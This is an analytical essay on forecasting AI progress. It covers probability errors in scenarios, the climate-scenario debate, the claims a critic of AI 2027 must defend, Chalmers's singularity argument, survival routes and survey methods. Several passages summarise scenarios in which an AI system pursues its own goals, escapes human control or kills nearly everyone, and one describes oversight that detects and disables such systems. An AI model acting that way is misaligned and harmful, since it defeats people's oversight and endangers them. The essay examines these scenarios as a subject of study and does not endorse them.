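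A critic can misuse the same arithmetic by considering each of the eight steps separately, giving each a 50% chance, and multiplying to get 0.4% for the whole story. But the steps may share a cause. Perhaps there is an even chance that current training methods will keep working on harder and harder tasks, and each step has a 90% chance if they do and a 10% chance if they don't. Each step alone still has a 50% chance, but the chance of all eight is half of 43%, or about 22%. In that case, the critic's answer is too low by a factor of more than 50 because he treated the steps as unrelated.

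Some steps also have substitutes. Suppose a story says that China steals an American model, and that the theft pushes the American company into taking risks. The critic gives the theft a 30% chance and multiplies the story's probability by that. But if no theft occurs, there might still be a 50% chance that a domestic rival creates the same pressure. The probability of the pressure is then 30% plus half of the remaining 70%, which is 65%. The story's ending therefore depends much less on the theft than the critic's multiplication implies, although the theft must happen for the story to come true exactly as written.

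Splitting an outcome into stages and multiplying their probabilities can make it look less likely than it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His best-known example is *Donald Trump's Six Stages of Doom* (2015), in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. At even odds for each, his chance was about 2%. Trump won the nomination, which doesn't by itself refute a 2% forecast, but the method was faulty. Surviving four stages is evidence of a candidate's support, so his odds at the fifth should be better than even.

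Both errors come from confusing one exact story with all the futures that share its outcome. If AI systems could escape human control by twenty separate routes, each with a 2% chance of being the one that happens, the chance of escape is 40%, but no single story has more than a 2% chance. A critic who shows that one of these stories is very unlikely therefore barely lowers the 40%. An author can also make a good case for the 40% without giving readers a reason to expect her particular story. Readers can avoid most of this confusion by asking how likely each step is, given everything before it, and whether the outcome could still happen if that step failed.

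### How stories change people's estimates

A scenario can't be more likely than any one of the events in it, but people often judge it to be. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment on 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The geometric mean of the estimates, which limits the effect of a few very high answers, was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the two together. The analysts found the suspension easier to believe when the invasion gave a reason for it.

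No analyst saw both versions, so nobody contradicted themselves directly. The wording of a question also affects how people answer. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, 65% of respondents thought the percentage of men in a health survey who were over 55 and had had a heart attack was higher than the percentage who had had a heart attack. When the researchers asked how many out of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% made this mistake. Someone judging an AI scenario could similarly ask in how many of 100 possible futures the outcome happens, and in how many of those it happens the way the scenario describes.

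Writing several stories instead of one can also lead people to assign probabilities that add up to too much. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock asked experts to put probabilities on sets of futures, including whether Quebec would leave Canada. The futures in each set were mutually exclusive and covered every possibility, so their probabilities should have added up to 1, and at first they roughly did. He then had the experts imagine in detail the different ways each future could come about, and asked again. The totals rose well above 1. Each new story made its own future seem more likely, but the experts didn't lower the probabilities of the others to compensate. The open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, inflated their totals the most.

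This is very close to what Shackle said people do when they think of a new possibility. He took the habit as a reason to give up probabilities, but it is also a reason to check them. Experts can notice the error if their probabilities for alternative futures add up to 1.5, but not if they only call each future "plausible".

In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler reported the same effect in a much simpler task. One group of students estimated a 58% chance that a randomly chosen death was from natural causes. Another group estimated the chances of heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their estimates added up to 73%.

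Later results are less uniform. Sloman and colleagues (2004), in *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking*, found that naming typical examples of a category barely changed people's estimates of its probability, and that naming unusual ones lowered them. If this carries over to scenarios, a set full of unusual routes to an AI disaster could make the disaster seem less likely to readers. Phadnis and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, found that using several scenarios didn't raise or lower working experts' confidence overall. After considering a scenario, the experts viewed an investment more or less favorably depending on how well it did in that scenario.

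The people who write a scenario may be the ones most easily persuaded by it. In the interview *The Only Winning Move*, Peter Scoblic accepts that a figure like 72% can suggest more knowledge than anyone has, but says stories are just as seductive. Planners who insist that a scenario is not a prediction may still adopt it as their working hypothesis and start seeing signs of it everywhere.

### What happened to the climate scenarios

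Climate scientists have already tried issuing scenarios without probabilities. In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions and declined to say which were more likely. In its 2001 assessment, the panel used them to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8 degrees Celsius by 2100.

Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford, objected to climate scenarios without probabilities in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (*Nature*, 2001). A government would respond very differently to 5.8 degrees of warming depending on whether it was a remote possibility or as likely as any other figure in the range. He argued that if the experts wouldn't estimate the odds, people who knew less would estimate them instead.

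Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied in the same journal two months later with *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They wrote that natural scientists get probabilities from repeated measurement, which is impossible for the twenty-first century. Emissions depend on people's choices about population, technology and policy. They feared that Schneider's approach would replace acknowledged uncertainty with spurious expert opinion.

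Schneider's prediction about users held up well. In 2011, researchers published four new pathways. The highest, RCP8.5, came from the upper end of the scenarios in which governments adopt no climate policy. Many studies then used it as "business as usual", as though it were the expected outcome. Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, pointed out that it would require a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century. Schwalm and colleagues defended it in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020). They found that total emissions since 2005 had stayed within 1% of the pathway, and considered it useful for planning up to mid-century. The two papers are partly about different periods, and a pathway can match fifteen years of emissions and still be a poor guide to 2100.

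Readers of a set of AI scenarios may take the middle one as the forecast, but many readers of the climate set took the top one. An author who gives no probabilities therefore can't predict which scenario readers will choose. Publishing a number might not have been enough to prevent this. The top climate pathway's position near the high end of the range of published scenarios was public, but "business as usual" was easier to repeat. That position also wasn't a probability, because researchers choose which scenarios to publish and may not choose them in proportion to their likelihood.

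### What to put the number on

Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, reject the choice between plausibility and probability as too narrow and want planners to consider more combinations. Millett recommends probabilities when there is time and money for the analysis, the team is comfortable with estimates that it will keep revising, and managers trust numbers. Those conditions concern the organisation, but what the scenario claims seems at least as important.

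An author who presents a scenario as a best guess implies that it is more likely than the alternatives, so readers can fairly ask how much more likely. For a scenario that recommends a policy, the useful number is the chance that the policy would work if governments adopted it. Authors have the strongest case for omitting a probability when a scenario is exploratory, because a figure such as 0.3% for one detailed path is hard to estimate and easy to misread as a reason to ignore all similar scenarios.

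Even there, the author can give probabilities for the classes of future that the stories illustrate. A team with six AI stories might give a 20% to 40% chance that AI systems will, by any route, be doing most AI research by the end of 2030, and a 15% chance that the next five years will look like none of the six. The range shows how little the team claims to know, and the 15% allows for the possibilities that worried Shackle. If the team won't give even these probabilities, it can at least print its reason for including each story beside the title. Anyone who quotes a story chosen for the damage its events would do will then see that the team didn't choose it as the most likely.

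## What rejecting a scenario commits you to

Someone can reject AI 2027 without believing in a *capability limit*, a level that AI capability never passes. Rejecting the scenario can seem to imply such a limit because AI 2027 gets many of its numbers by extending trends, and the obvious way for a rising trend to fail is to level off. Whether the doubter's position requires a limit depends on which part of the scenario they reject, and on whether they think it will come true late or never.

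### Which part the critic rejects

AI 2027 combines at least seven claims, and a critic could deny any of them. (The human response in the table comes from the race ending.)

| Part | What happens in AI 2027 | What a critic might say instead |
|---|---|---|
| Capability level | AI systems become smarter than people in every way | They will never match good researchers at choosing what to study |
| Date | They overtake the best researchers in 2027 | They will do so in the 2040s |
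| Route | Models of the present kind get there with more computing power and training | Getting there will take a different design |
| Takeoff speed | Automated research leads to superintelligence within months | It will take ten years, because experiments still need time and chips |
| AI behaviour | The newest system pursues its own goals | It will do what its developers ask |
| Deployment | Companies and governments soon give AI systems important work | Laws, lawsuits and habit will hold this up for decades |
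| Human response | OpenBrain keeps using a system it distrusts, for fear of China | The two governments will agree to slow down |

The scenario as written is false if any one of these claims is false. Someone who rejects it is therefore saying only that at least one claim is false, without saying which. For example, a critic who thinks AI systems will do as they are told can still accept every date in the story. A critic can also think the whole story is unlikely without thinking any particular claim is false, because the probabilities of its parts multiply.

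In the last column, only the reply about capability level limits what AI systems can ever do, and it limits only a single skill. The reply about the route limits one method, since a different design could still succeed. The other five replies are compatible with superintelligence.

The parts of a scenario also affect each other. A critic who expects ten years between automated research and superintelligence must also reject every later date in the scenario, and governments with that much more time might respond differently. One objection can therefore rule out much of the scenario without implying a limit on what AI can eventually do.

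### Slower, slowing and limited progress

Even a critic who doubts only a scenario's capability claims doesn't have to argue that AI capabilities will hit a limit. Suppose AI systems can do software tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, and a scenario requires systems that can do tasks of about 1,000 hours, or six months of full-time work. Reaching that threshold takes six doublings of the time horizon, since 16 × 2⁶ is 1,024. If the time horizon doubles every 4 months, as the scenario's author assumes, AI systems reach the threshold in 24 months.

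Progress could be *slower* than that. If each doubling takes 8 months, the six doublings take 48 months. Progress could also be *slowing*. If the first doubling takes 4 months and each one takes 25% longer than the last, the six doublings take 4, 5, 6.25, 7.8, 9.8 and 12.2 months, or about 45 in total.

Progress could also be *limited*. Suppose the first 4 months bring one doubling, and every 4-month period after that brings 80% of the previous period's gain. The gains are 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on, so the total approaches 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 doublings but never exceeds it. AI systems would never do tasks longer than 512 hours, however long companies kept trying.

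| Progress | Doublings after 12 months | After 24 months | After 48 months | Six doublings reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the scenario | 3 | 6 | 12 | 24 months |
| Slower | 1.5 | 3 | 6 | 48 months |
| Slowing | 2.5 | 4.1 | 6.2 | About 45 months |
| Limited | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.7 | Never |

Critics who expect slower or slowing progress think the scenario's dates are about two years too early. Only critics who expect limited progress think AI systems will never reach the threshold.

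After a year, slowing progress has produced 2.5 doublings and limited progress 2.4, a difference too small for any real measurement of AI capability to detect. A critic who sees each doubling take longer than the last therefore can't yet conclude that a limit is coming. Nor can a defender rule out a limit by pointing to continued progress, because AI systems in the limited case are still improving after four years.

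A limit also matters only if it is low enough to prevent the scenario's events. If the scenario needed four doublings instead of six, limited progress would reach that point within 32 months. A critic who says AI must level off eventually is probably right, because physics limits any machine, but this doesn't count against a scenario whose events all happen below that limit.

A slowdown can delay an outcome for so long that it is close to "never", even if progress has no limit. If each doubling takes 25% longer than the last, 20 doublings take about 114 years, compared with less than 7 years at the scenario's constant pace. A planner could treat a wait that long as a limit, but a philosopher asking what will eventually happen would still have to distinguish the two.

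The assumed pace also matters when forecasts extend real measurements. Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that if METR's time horizon kept doubling every seven months, as it had since 2019, AI agents could do week-long projects by the late 2020s. If a more recent acceleration continued, they could do so by late 2026 or early 2027. Someone who chose the later date would still be extending the same measurements, over a longer period, without assuming that progress levels off.

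### What "never" requires

The friend's inference is much better when the critic says "never". If no limit lies below the threshold, people keep trying to reach it, and nothing stops them, they will eventually succeed, even if it takes a century. A critic who says that AI systems will never reach it therefore has to defend at least one of three claims: that there is a limit, that people will choose not to build such systems and stick to that choice, or that something will stop the work for good. A war that put every chip factory out of action for ten years wouldn't be enough, because it would only delay the work by about ten years.

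In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) sets out the case for "eventually" in detail. He distinguishes AI, which is as intelligent as an average human, from AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++, which is as far beyond that as a human is beyond a mouse. He argues that, "absent defeaters", there will be AI within centuries, AI+ within decades of that, and AI++ within decades of AI+.

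He defines a defeater as anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Nuclear war, a ban or a general loss of interest could each be one. He keeps the definition narrow because, if a defeater were anything that prevented superintelligence, the argument would show only that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it, which is true of everything. A capability limit is not a defeater, because it means the systems never had that capacity, so anyone who believes in a limit has to dispute the steps of the argument.

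Chalmers argues for human-level AI by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it faster. A critic who thinks the limit of AI is below the human level has to explain why nobody can reproduce something that already exists. They might say that the brain relies on processes that no machine can copy, or that evolution was extraordinarily lucky. A critic who puts the limit exactly at the human level has to explain why evolution happened to stop at the highest possible level of intelligence.

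The step from human-level AI to AI+ depends on how people build the AI. Programmers can usually improve a program or a training method, and the improved version would be more intelligent. Copying a human brain is different, because even a perfect copy would be no smarter than the original. Chalmers thinks brain copies would still help researchers find a method they could improve.

Chalmers considers diminishing returns the most serious threat to the last step. A 10% increase in intelligence might let a system design a successor that is only 5% more intelligent, which then designs one that is 2.5% more intelligent. If the gains keep halving, the total never exceeds about 21%, which is limited progress of the kind in the table. Chalmers doubts this would happen, because small differences in ability among people lead to big differences in what they design. His example is Alan Turing, who helped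 to invent the computer, whereas an average person would have designed nothing of importance. The comparison seems weak, since it is little evidence of whether each later gain would be as productive as the one before. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the whole case rests on assumptions about growth that have too little support, and that Chalmers's defence doesn't overcome this.

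Growth in one ability might also not lead to growth in others. AI systems could become far better at programming, and at building better programmers, without getting much better at science, politics or war. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle. A critic who expects one can accept runaway progress in programming and still reject most of a scenario's claims about the wider world.

Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was that people, or the AI systems they built, would decide not to continue. When he discussed this at West Point, the American military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that their government wouldn't try to stop the research, because a foreign power would then be more likely to get there first. Prinz (2013) concluded that the likelihood of AI++ depends on the likelihood of the defeaters. The argument includes no estimate of that likelihood, so someone can accept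 every step and still think superintelligence unlikely.

Chalmers is also a good counterexample to the friend's inference. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, although he thought it more likely than not before 2100. With those views he would have rejected AI 2027's dates, but he still defended the claim that superintelligence will come unless something stops people from building it.

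AI 2040 is another counterexample, because the delay in that scenario comes from a deal between the United States and China, not from a technical barrier. Axios reported that the AI Futures Project thinks people can delay superintelligence but can't prevent it.

Limits and interruptions are sometimes hard to tell apart. Chalmers says a shortage of resources could count as either. A critic who expects AI companies to run out of electricity doesn't have to decide which it is, but does have to say whether building more power stations would solve the problem. If it would, the critic has given a reason to expect a delay.

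### Avoiding catastrophe without a limit

Some critics mainly want to reject AI 2027's race ending, in which AI kills nearly everyone. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from an argument with two premises. AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and the three philosophers describe four main ways for that to happen:

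- *Technical plateau*: the science is too hard, so nobody ever builds such powerful systems.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research.
- *Alignment*: powerful systems exist, but their goals don't lead them to destroy humanity.
- *Oversight*: people reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

Cappelen and colleagues consider four ways humanity could survive advanced AI, and only one of them, a technical plateau, is a limit on capability. To estimate the chance of catastrophe, they ask how likely each way is to work if the ones before it have failed. One of their imaginary forecasters gives a technical plateau 10%, a cultural plateau 20%, alignment 50% and oversight 40%. The chance that all four fail is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21.6%, which leaves a 78.4% chance of survival. The technical plateau accounts for only 10 of those 78.4 percentage points, while alignment accounts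 for 36.

A technical plateau has to be low and permanent to prevent AI from becoming dangerous. Cappelen and colleagues grant that larger language models may not lead to AGI and that good training data may run out, but they think these problems matter more for the next few decades than for the few thousand years they consider. A plateau at the human level might not be low enough, because millions of human-level AI systems in charge of weapons and large parts of the economy could be dangerous.

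A cultural plateau has to last just as long. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but no ban that followed an accident has shaped a technology for a thousand years. In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues add that protests against automation have usually only delayed it. They cite New Jersey as the exception because it still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol.

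These demands are reasonable for someone who says AI will never destroy humanity, but far too strict for someone who rejects a story about the next few years. If language models stall in 2028 and researchers need until 2050 to find something better, AI 2027 is wrong, even though the stall wouldn't count as a technical plateau over a few thousand years.

### AI as a normal technology

Real critics of fast scenarios disagree with them about different questions. Sarma and colleagues identify three *cruxes*, meaning questions on which people's expectations turn:

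- *Capability*: will existing kinds of models reach AGI with more computing power and data, or does AGI need new methods?
- *Diffusion*: once AGI exists, how quickly will it change the economy and society?
- *Takeoff*: once AI systems reach the human level, how quickly will they improve?

A person can expect AGI by 2030 but think it will spread through the economy slowly, or expect a long wait for AGI followed by very fast progress.

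"AI as Normal Technology", the best-known alternative to AI 2027, is mostly about the diffusion of AI through the economy. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published it in April 2025, the same month AI 2027 came out. They expect AI to bring gradual growth, as earlier inventions did, and want governments to prepare by building resilience. Sarma and colleagues cite them in describing "economic skeptics", who may accept that AGI-level systems will come fairly soon but doubt that they will transform the economy quickly. Companies have to reorganise their work, regulators have to approve new uses, robots and factories take time to build, and workers or voters may resist.

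Most of this is a limit on the speed of adoption, but the essay also suggests limits on performance in a few tasks. Chance limits how well anyone can predict geopolitical events, for example, and Narayanan and Kapoor think trained people already do nearly as well as possible. That limit would apply to a superintelligence too, but an AI system doesn't need to predict wars better than people do to take over AI research.

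The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which calls the biggest disagreement "paradigmatic". The project expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to become so capable that estimates of what it can't do will no longer matter. That moves the argument from diffusion to takeoff. A hospital may take years to adopt today's AI because the staff have to redesign their work around it, but a much more capable system might do the redesigning.

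This reply means that if Narayanan and Kapoor rely on slow adoption, they have to say either that the barriers would also hold back far more capable systems or that such systems won't exist for a long time. Some barriers would still slow these systems down. A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however intelligent its designer. Others, such as a shortage of people who know how to use the software, might disappear. To argue that such systems are a long way off, they need a later date or a slower takeoff, neither of which requires a limit.

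In November 2025, the two groups published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). They agree that a strong form of AGI would not be a normal technology if somebody built and deployed it in the near future. The AI 2027 group thinks that within a decade this could lead to superintelligence and even to swarms of solar collectors around the Sun. The dispute is narrower than the two titles suggest, because both sides accept that sufficiently powerful AI would be extraordinary, though they disagree about whether it is coming soon.

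Evidence about adoption can't settle that. In a METR experiment that Sarma and colleagues cite, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. A study of Danish workers found almost no effect on the labour market. But the programmers used tools from early 2025, and the Danish data end in early 2024, so we can't infer much from either result about the systems of 2026. Both sides should also expect slow early effects. Electricity took decades to raise measured productivity, but it still transformed the economy. Sarma and colleagues suspect that nobody will resolve the diffusion question until much more capable systems run into the barriers.

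### Bottlenecks and the limits of language models

Sarma and colleagues describe a "persistent bottleneck" view of takeoff. Its supporters think a decade or more could pass between AI that can do all AI research and superintelligent AI. Better algorithms may become harder to find, or progress may depend on hardware, data or theoretical insights that AI can't easily speed up. For example, thousands of AI systems doing research would help little if they all had to wait for the same chips to finish an experiment.

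On this view, bottlenecks make progress slower or cause it to slow over time. They limit capability only if the gains shrink so fast that their total stops short of superintelligence. Critics answer that capable systems would find ways around the bottlenecks.

If bottlenecks were already holding progress back, measurements of AI capabilities should show it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for changes of pace in four measures. Progress had sped up on three: a general index that combines many tests, METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematical ability. The change came with "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Those models brought a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it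 had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

These results are evidence against the view that AI progress was already levelling off in early 2026. They are less relevant to the bottleneck view, which concerns what happens after AI systems take over AI research. The acceleration could have come from a new training method rather than from AI speeding up its own development. Sarma and colleagues warn that even a rise in the share of research that is automated may prove little, because companies may need the extra automation just to keep progress at its current pace.

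The results also fit Chalmers's correlation obstacle. The measures that sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically, so companies can train models on huge numbers of attempts. This gets around the limited supply of human-written text, which by one estimate will run out between 2026 and 2032. But it may not work for abilities that are harder to check, such as judging which research question is worth a year's work, and Epoch AI says the speed-up may not extend to such tasks. A critic could reasonably expect AI to become superhuman at programming well before it can run a laboratory competently.

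Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who won the Turing Award, does assert a limit, but only for language models. According to Sarma and colleagues, he argues that they can't reach human-level intelligence because they have no model of how the world works, no grounding in the senses and no capacity to plan. He has proposed a different design that would learn by observing the world, and in 2024 he said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. He therefore rejects AI 2027's route to human-level AI, and probably its date, but still expects AI to reach that level.

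Evidence from 2026 weakens LeCun's case on planning. A system with the 12-hour time horizon that METR measured in February must be doing something that serves the purpose of planning, at least in programming. Sarma and colleagues also report that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored about 85% on the ARC-AGI puzzles, which their designer built so that memorised answers would not solve them, but they say it is unclear whether such scores show real abstract reasoning or skill at one kind of puzzle. Neither result shows that language models can reach the human level in everything, so LeCun could still be right that they can't. His claim is also hard to test, because companies keep adding new kinds of training and software tools to their models. If one of these systems did reach the human level, people could argue over whether it was still a language model.

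A limit on language models might not delay AI by much. Even if they can't reach the human level themselves, they could be good enough at research to help people find a design that can. A critic who predicts a long delay must also claim that language models can't make the necessary discoveries. Some people in the capability debate do claim this, arguing that a new approach requires creative leaps that present systems can't reliably produce, so human researchers will have to find it. This claim is more specific than "language models will hit a wall", and researchers could test it by asking models to find methods that people have discovered but not yet published.

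### What a critic owes

A critic who rejects a scenario doesn't always have to offer an alternative, though Kokotajlo and colleagues invite readers to "debate and counter this scenario" and offer prizes for alternative scenarios.

If a critic claims only that AI 2027 doesn't justify its forecast, one doubtful step is enough, as long as the rest of the scenario depends on it. Suppose the critic shows that OpenBrain wouldn't have enough chips to run the experiments its AI researchers design. The fast takeoff and the dates that follow from it would then have no support, and the critic wouldn't need to know what will happen instead.

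Finding a flaw in one scenario doesn't show that superintelligence won't arrive this decade, or that governments can safely ignore the possibility, because those claims cover every route to superintelligence. A critic who makes either claim needs a reason that applies to all the routes, such as a chip shortage that no company could avoid, or at least a probability for the outcome. A rival scenario doesn't help much, since it would be only one path among many.

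Cappelen and colleagues want to focus on survival stories so that sceptics have to explain how humanity will survive, instead of just criticising stories of destruction. That demand is fair to people who are sure that AI is safe. Somebody who gives each of the four ways of surviving a 50% chance, if the earlier ones have failed, should put the chance of catastrophe at 6.25%. To get down to one in ten thousand, they would need 90% confidence in each.

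But the method treats any route to survival that isn't on the list as impossible. The philosopher Leonard Dung suggested a fifth, in which well-behaved AI systems keep the dangerous ones in check. If that also has a 50% chance when the other four fail, the estimated risk falls from 6.25% to about 3%. Cappelen and colleagues accepted the addition and agreed that their method gives an upper bound, but they doubt that it overestimates the risk by much. They compare it to listing the reasons why a friend might miss a party, since the real reason is rarely something nobody thought of. That comparison overstates how reliable their list is, because we know from experience why people miss parties but have never seen a civilisation live with extremely powerful AI.

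Chalmers divides the burden more evenly. Opponents of the argument for superintelligence should say where they think it fails, and its supporters should make the case that nothing will block it. By this standard, critics of AI 2027 have less to do than if they had to write a rival scenario, but its authors also have to defend it. The AI Futures Project wrote that its strongest response to Narayanan and Kapoor was everything it had published. Nobody can answer all of that at once, so critics need to know which few steps the authors think matter most.

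A critic can state their own forecast with three probabilities. They might give a 70% chance that AI systems will ever match the best human researchers, a 10% chance that this happens by the end of 2028, and, if it does, a 50% chance that superintelligence follows within three years. A friend who assumed the critic believed in a limit on AI can now see that the critic gives that at most a 30% chance, since the 30% also covers a permanent ban or a lasting disaster. If AI 2027 would put the 10% much higher and agree with the rest, the two sides can stop arguing about limits and compare their reasons for the date.

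## Making and scoring a dated forecast

A critic who gives AI a 10% chance of matching the best researchers by the end of 2028 should be able to explain how they reached that number. Forecasters produce such a number by defining the event, writing rules for deciding whether it has happened, and choosing a way to estimate its probability. They then state the forecast's conditions and publish probabilities for several dates. After some of those dates have passed, anyone can score the forecasts.

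### Defining the event

The definition of an event can move a forecast by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, one of a series run by the research group AI Impacts. The researchers forecast two milestones. *High-level machine intelligence* arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Full automation of labour* arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The pooled forecast reached 50% in 2047 for the first milestone and in 2116 for the second, a gap of 69 years.

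Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. Slow adoption by employers shouldn't explain the gap between the forecast dates for tasks and occupations, because the researchers told respondents to consider only what was feasible. The gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it isn't peculiar to one sample.

Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents expected the automation of occupations to come later than the automation of tasks. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after respondents had considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job that they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon may have made complete automation seem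 further away. Some people may also not have thought of physical work until they read the word "occupation".

AI Impacts collected answers for its next round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, so the forecasts were nearly two years old when they appeared. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, the 50% date moved to 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. The gap between the two dates shrank to 56 years, still far larger than the five-year change in the date for tasks. Only 10% of those invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because their employers now publish less.

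With a looser definition, some researchers think the event has already happened. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained on, and 22.3% said that AGI already existed. The sample is small. The result doesn't conflict with 2042, because "a wide range" is a much lower bar than "every task".

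### Deciding how the question will resolve

Besides defining the event that respondents should imagine, a forecasting question needs resolution criteria that a stranger can use to check whether it happened. The Forecasting Research Institute has to write many such criteria for a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the survey's purpose as recording what these groups expect from AI and why. In a discussion accompanying *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel, the organisers explain how they turned vague concerns into questions. They asked panelists to list limitations of AI in their own words, then used the most common answers to write a question that could resolve in a later survey.

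Forecasters can turn a worry about AI's effect on junior programmers into a question about hiring. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, panelists forecast the share of new hires at the top 15 technology companies who have no more than a year's experience. The median expert expected it to stay near 7% through 2040, compared with 15% in 2019 and 2023. Anyone with the hiring records can check the forecast. But a recession could also keep the share low, so a correct forecast wouldn't prove that the forecaster understood AI.

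When nobody knows how to measure an event, organisers can ask a panel to judge whether it has happened. The institute did this for AGI, which it defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It asked forecasters whether most panelists would agree that such AI existed. This method guarantees an answer, but forecasters are then partly predicting the panel's opinions.

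Answers to such questions are easy to misreport. The organisers asked panelists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress, and the average expert answered 23%. *Introducing LEAP* first presented this as a 23% probability of the scenario, and the organisers later corrected it. A panelist who was sure that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario would have given it almost no chance of winning a majority.

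Criteria can also require more than the forecaster cares about. Sarma and colleagues note that some of Metaculus's AGI criteria include robotics. A company could automate all its AI research while such a question stayed open because no robot was good enough. Someone using the forecast date to plan for automated research would then be relying on a date for a different event.

### Asking people for probabilities

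Even with a fixed definition, people's forecasts can depend on how the question is asked. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the years by which the event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, and the other half for the chance that it would happen within a given number of years. A consistent person would give the same forecast either way. Adamczewski (2024) published the raw answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*. The median respondent asked for a date expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 20 years. Among those asked for a probability, the median answer was 30% within 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years.

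Grace and colleagues gave both versions equal weight because they don't know which is more accurate. To combine the answers, they fitted a gamma distribution, a curve with a long tail towards later dates, to each person's three points, then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year.

Adamczewski found problems in this procedure. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't always pass through three points. One respondent's 90% chance within 150 years became 99.98% in the fitted curve. Such errors barely affected the pooled result, but the choice of average mattered more. If two people give an event 1% and 10%, the mean is 5.5%. If the lower forecast drops to 0.1%, the mean is still about 5%, even though one person now thinks the event ten times less likely.

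Adamczewski used the median instead and combined the answers about tasks and occupations. His pooled forecast gives complete automation a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. One survey can therefore yield 2047, 2073 or 2116 as "the date when researchers expect AI to do everything". The 2073 date makes sense if the two questions described the same event in different words, but it doesn't describe either event if people who read "occupation" were thinking of robots. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence in combining the answers and very low confidence that the median is an improvement.

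His stronger recommendation is to show how much the respondents disagree. For automation by 2048, the middle half of their estimates ranged from 1% to 60%. A reader who sees only the pooled estimate of 20% might think most researchers gave roughly that figure.

People on Metaculus can revise their probabilities whenever news arrives, so there is no wait of almost two years for the combined forecast to be published. But participants can also see what others think, which makes their judgements less independent. A hundred people who have all moved towards the displayed number provide less information than a hundred people who judged separately.

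### Extending a trend

A forecaster can also start with a measurement and assume that past growth will continue. In February 2026, METR measured a time horizon of 12 hours at a 50% success rate. To predict when the horizon will reach 167 hours, a working month, the forecaster can count the doublings needed. The horizon must become 13.9 times as long, which takes about 3.8 doublings.

METR published three doubling times in January 2026, each calculated over a different period. Multiplying each by 3.8 gives these dates:

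| Models included | Doubling time | Wait from February 2026 | Working-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | About 11 months | Early 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | About 16 months | Mid-2027 |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | About 25 months | Early 2028 |

Changing only the period used to estimate the trend moves the forecast date by more than a year. A short period captures a recent acceleration, but it contains fewer models, and a forecaster may mistake a brief spurt for a trend. Even for the period since 2023, METR's uncertainty range for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which implies a wait of 13 to 20 months.

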